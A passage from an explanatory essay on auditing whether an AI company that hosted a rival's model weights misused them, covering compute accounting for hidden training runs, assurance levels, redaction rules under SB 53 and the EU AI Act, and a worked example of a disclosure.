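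But 300,000 hours is far more than B would need to fine-tune a model on A's material. Fine-tuning a model with 34.7 billion active parameters on a billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, by the earlier estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would finish in about 58 hours, so the missing time would be enough for about 5,000 such runs. To rule out one run from the totals alone, B would have to account for more than 99.999% of its capacity, which no real data centre is likely to manage.

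Matching is much better at ruling out large runs. Training a model like MAI-Thinking-1's base from scratch would take about 1.9 million hours at the same speed, over six times what is missing from June. But B could spread a hidden run over several months, and if every month had a gap as large as June's, B would have enough time for the whole run after about six and a half months. The expert therefore needs to add up the gaps for the whole period since B received A's secrets, even if B trained its released model in only one of those months.

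The 6.9 million logged hours need checking too, because B could log a training job as customer service. The expert can pick jobs at random and rerun part of each one. For a declared training run, the expert can also calculate how many hours it should have taken:

hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a processor's peak speed that goes into the model's necessary calculations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends a high estimate. A low one could hide other work. Suppose B's main run took 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations on processors that each have a peak of 9 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At 40% utilisation, the run accounts for 2.0 million processor-hours. If the expert accepted 30%, it would account for 2.67 million, and B could pass off 670,000 processor-hours of other work as part of the main run.

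Even an honest company's numbers may not match. Training software often repeats calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A dishonest company could claim such repetition to explain extra hours, so the expert should check whether the training software actually repeats calculations.

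These calculations cover only the machines the expert knows about, and B could rent others. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers total each customer's computing and compare it with the processor-hours billed. The expert could request those totals from B's providers and search B's accounts for payments to any provider B did not list. These checks would probably uncover an ordinary rental, but not machines that a friendly company lent for free.

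### How much assurance an expert can give

Accountants offer two levels of assurance about a company's accounts. After a limited review, which gives "limited" assurance, they typically report that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest a material error. After a full audit, which gives "reasonable" assurance but not certainty, they can give a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. Readers can easily overrate "nothing came to our attention", because a reviewer who hardly looked could honestly say it.

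An expert who has only read B's documents could report that nothing in them suggests B copied A's weights. An expert who has run a lineage test on the right file could state that B's model does not descend from those weights. B would mislead people if it published the first conclusion as the second.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the most advanced AI developers. The audits would cover safety and security, including model theft, but not disputes between companies. The levels are still useful here because they specify when an auditor could find an undeclared training run.

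| Level | Typical work | Can it find undeclared runs? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly querying models and reading selected documents | No | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Several months, with internal records, staff interviews and samples of training logs | No | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Major runs, if the compute accounting is adequate | Several million dollars a year |
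| 4: very high | Continuous checks, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Even relatively small ones | Several million dollars a year |

They describe these costs as very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible, but thought that with heavy investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. So for now, B probably can't buy an audit that would rule out a small hidden run at any price. An eight-week inspection by two specialists would cost about as much as a level 1 audit, so A shouldn't expect it to expose a careful deception.

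Each claim in B's disclosure should have its own level, because a single level for the whole disclosure would hide how much the evidence varies between claims. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list anything the auditor did not examine and why, including refusals of access. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as existing auditing standards provide.

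### Rules for redaction

B can't show everyone everything, but a redaction could hide either a trade secret or a breach. California's SB 53 handles this sensibly. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety documents, but lets them redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. According to the text on AGORA, a developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

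The law also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, but only the state attorney general can sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A would therefore need its own contract term against false statements by B. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the general approach: companies disclose their evidence and public bodies verify it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

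B could follow the same rule and replace each black bar with a short note, such as "data mixture of the main run; B's trade secret; read by the expert". SB 53's trade secret exception covers the developer's own secrets, but B's file may also contain A's, so each note should identify whose secret it protects. Keeping the unredacted file for five years may also not be long enough. US federal law gives an owner three years to sue from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation, and A might not discover it for six years. B should therefore keep the file for longer and deposit its hash with a third party.

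Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026), requires authorities to protect the "confidential business information or trade secrets, including source code" that companies give them. It makes exceptions for the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include whistleblowing. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds that everyone involved in applying the Act should respect the confidentiality of what they learn.

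Legal writers disagree about how well this works. Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that a company can obstruct a regulator just by claiming that something is secret, because the Act has no procedure for testing the claim. Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify the claim, after which the regulator would automatically see the material in a secure setting. Margoni and King read the Act as limiting what authorities may pass on, not what companies must give them. But they want an independent authority to review each claim of secrecy, since companies could otherwise approve their own.

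They rely partly on a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company that had refused to explain its scoring fully to a person it had assessed. The court held that the company must at least give the disputed information to a court or authority, which would then weigh the two interests. That case concerned data protection, but A and B could use the same arrangement, with B proposing each redaction and the expert reading the hidden text and deciding. In an earlier case about public contracts, the court held that an authority should, where possible, disclose the essential content of a genuine secret in neutral form. B could likewise describe an exception without naming the engineer or the file.

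### A disclosure from start to finish

Suppose B received A's weights in January 2025 and hosted them until the end of March 2026. B trained its own model in June and released it in July. The hosting contract provided for a neutral expert, whom both companies chose and paid. The day before A delivered the weights, B deposited a commitment to its existing research notes. In June, B generated its starting weights from a random number that the expert supplied.

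After the release, A asks for an inspection and gives the expert a list of twelve features of its training recipe. The expert begins with B's access records. B had promised to limit access to 40 named engineers, but the logs list 41 people, including a contractor who had access for two days during a breakdown. One of the 40 left the hosting team in July 2025 and joined the research group seven months later, although B's rule required a one-year wait. B deleted A's working files on time, at the end of April, but one backup survived for another 19 days.

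The expert then runs a lineage test, which finds no connection between the two models. Ideally, secure hardware would keep each company's weights hidden even from the expert. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. The expert therefore uses an isolated computer in a guarded building instead. A search of B's training record finds none of A's documents.

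Of the 300,000 processor-hours missing in June, repair records and electricity readings account for 260,000. The remaining 40,000 are too few for a full training run but enough for nearly 700 of the fine-tuning runs calculated above. The expert repeats the analysis for the previous seventeen months and again finds too few unexplained hours for a full run but enough for many fine-tuning runs.

Two of A's twelve features appear in B's recipe. One is in the research notes that B committed to before it received anything from A. B's researchers adopted the other in April 2026, two months after the hosting engineer joined them. Their records show that they tested it against four alternatives, and the engineer denies suggesting it. The expert believes the engineer but can't rule out a casual remark, so the expert records the answer as "could not determine".

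B can now write its one-page public statement, which might read:

> From January 2025 to March 2026, we hosted another company's AI model. An independent expert chosen by both companies examined our records up to 30 September 2026. The expert concluded that the model we released in July does not descend from the hosted model's weights, and found none of that company's documents in the data of our declared training runs. The expert could not determine whether one of our training techniques came from that company, and could not rule out that small training runs were missing from our records. We broke our own rules on access once and on staff transfers once, and deleted one backup 19 days late.

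B's lawyers would probably want to end the disclosure after the third sentence, but readers would then assume that the expert had cleared B of everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company publish a summary of its audit together with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. The expert should refuse to confirm that the shortened disclosure is fair.

The file for A might run to ten pages. It would list every file B received and when B deleted it, describe the three exceptions by job title, and give rough totals for computing use. It would also contain the expert's answer to each of A's questions, with its level of assurance, and a note on every redaction. It would not identify the two matching features, because that would reveal part of B's recipe.

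The sealed file would hold the access logs, the register of training runs, the training record, B's experiment notes, the interviews and A's list of features. Neither company may read all of it. The expert deposits a hash of the file and keeps the file encrypted, and only an arbitrator can order someone to open it.

A's general suspicion has narrowed to one unanswered question. A could accept the result, negotiate a small licence fee, or ask an arbitrator to open the part of the sealed file that concerns the disputed technique. The arbitrator would need to see the April experiments and the engineer's interview, but not the rest of B's recipe.

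### How a disclosure can leak a secret

B could give away the size of its model by publishing two harmless-looking numbers. Suppose the file for A stated that the main run took 2.0 million processor-hours and used 30 trillion tokens. A knows roughly how fast B's processors are, so it could estimate the total at 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations and rearrange the formula for training compute:

N = C / (6 × D) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 3 × 10¹³) = 40 billion

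A would have learned the number of active parameters, which B never meant to reveal. If B gave the training time only as "between 1 and 4 million hours", A could narrow the parameter count only to between 20 and 80 billion. If B also withheld the number of tokens, A would learn even less. The expert can check the exact figures, so A loses little by seeing only a range.

A denial can be just as revealing. If B announced that it "did not use A's technique of saving mathematics for the last stage", it would publish A's secret. B's public statement should therefore say only that B did not use A's confidential methods, and the sealed file should identify them.

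Lists of training data are a harder case. Margoni and King argue that naming the main datasets would rarely reveal how a developer selected them, because many different methods could produce a similar collection. This is convincing for the broad public summary that the EU requires. But A's researchers could probably reconstruct much of B's filter from a list of every web page B used and how often, so only the expert should see that list.

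Readers can also compare one year's disclosure with the next. If B reported 41 licensed datasets one year and 42 the next, and a medical publisher had announced an unnamed AI customer in between, competitors could guess that the customer was B. Rounding the number would prevent this and barely disadvantage A.

### The burden on innocent companies

B has to open its records, help pay for an expert and publish its mistakes even if it has done nothing wrong, whereas in an American court A would have to prove its case. A guilty company that kept tidy records and hid one training run might even look better than an honest one that reported three exceptions.

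This is a good reason not to demand such a disclosure from every developer whose model resembles a competitor's. But a host agreed to receive the secret and could include the cost of these records in its price. It also needs access logs and computing bills for its own purposes, so much of the evidence already exists. The disclosure may also be B's only way to answer a false rumour.

The expense is still a problem for smaller hosts. A $1 million level 2 audit would take a fifth of the yearly revenue of a host that earned $5 million, and a large developer could demand one just to put pressure on it. The contract could routinely require only the public statement and the owner's file, and require an expert's inspection only if A produced specific grounds for suspicion, such as a positive lineage test or a witness's report. A could also agree to pay B's share of the cost if the expert found no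 breach.

B also needs a reason to be honest about small breaches. If the penalty for a late deletion is the same whether B reports it or the expert discovers it, B may prefer to keep quiet. The contract should set a lower penalty for exceptions that B reports promptly, and copy SB 53's protection for reasonable statements made in good faith. It should also list the records B has to keep, so that A can't treat the absence of any other record as a sign of a breach.
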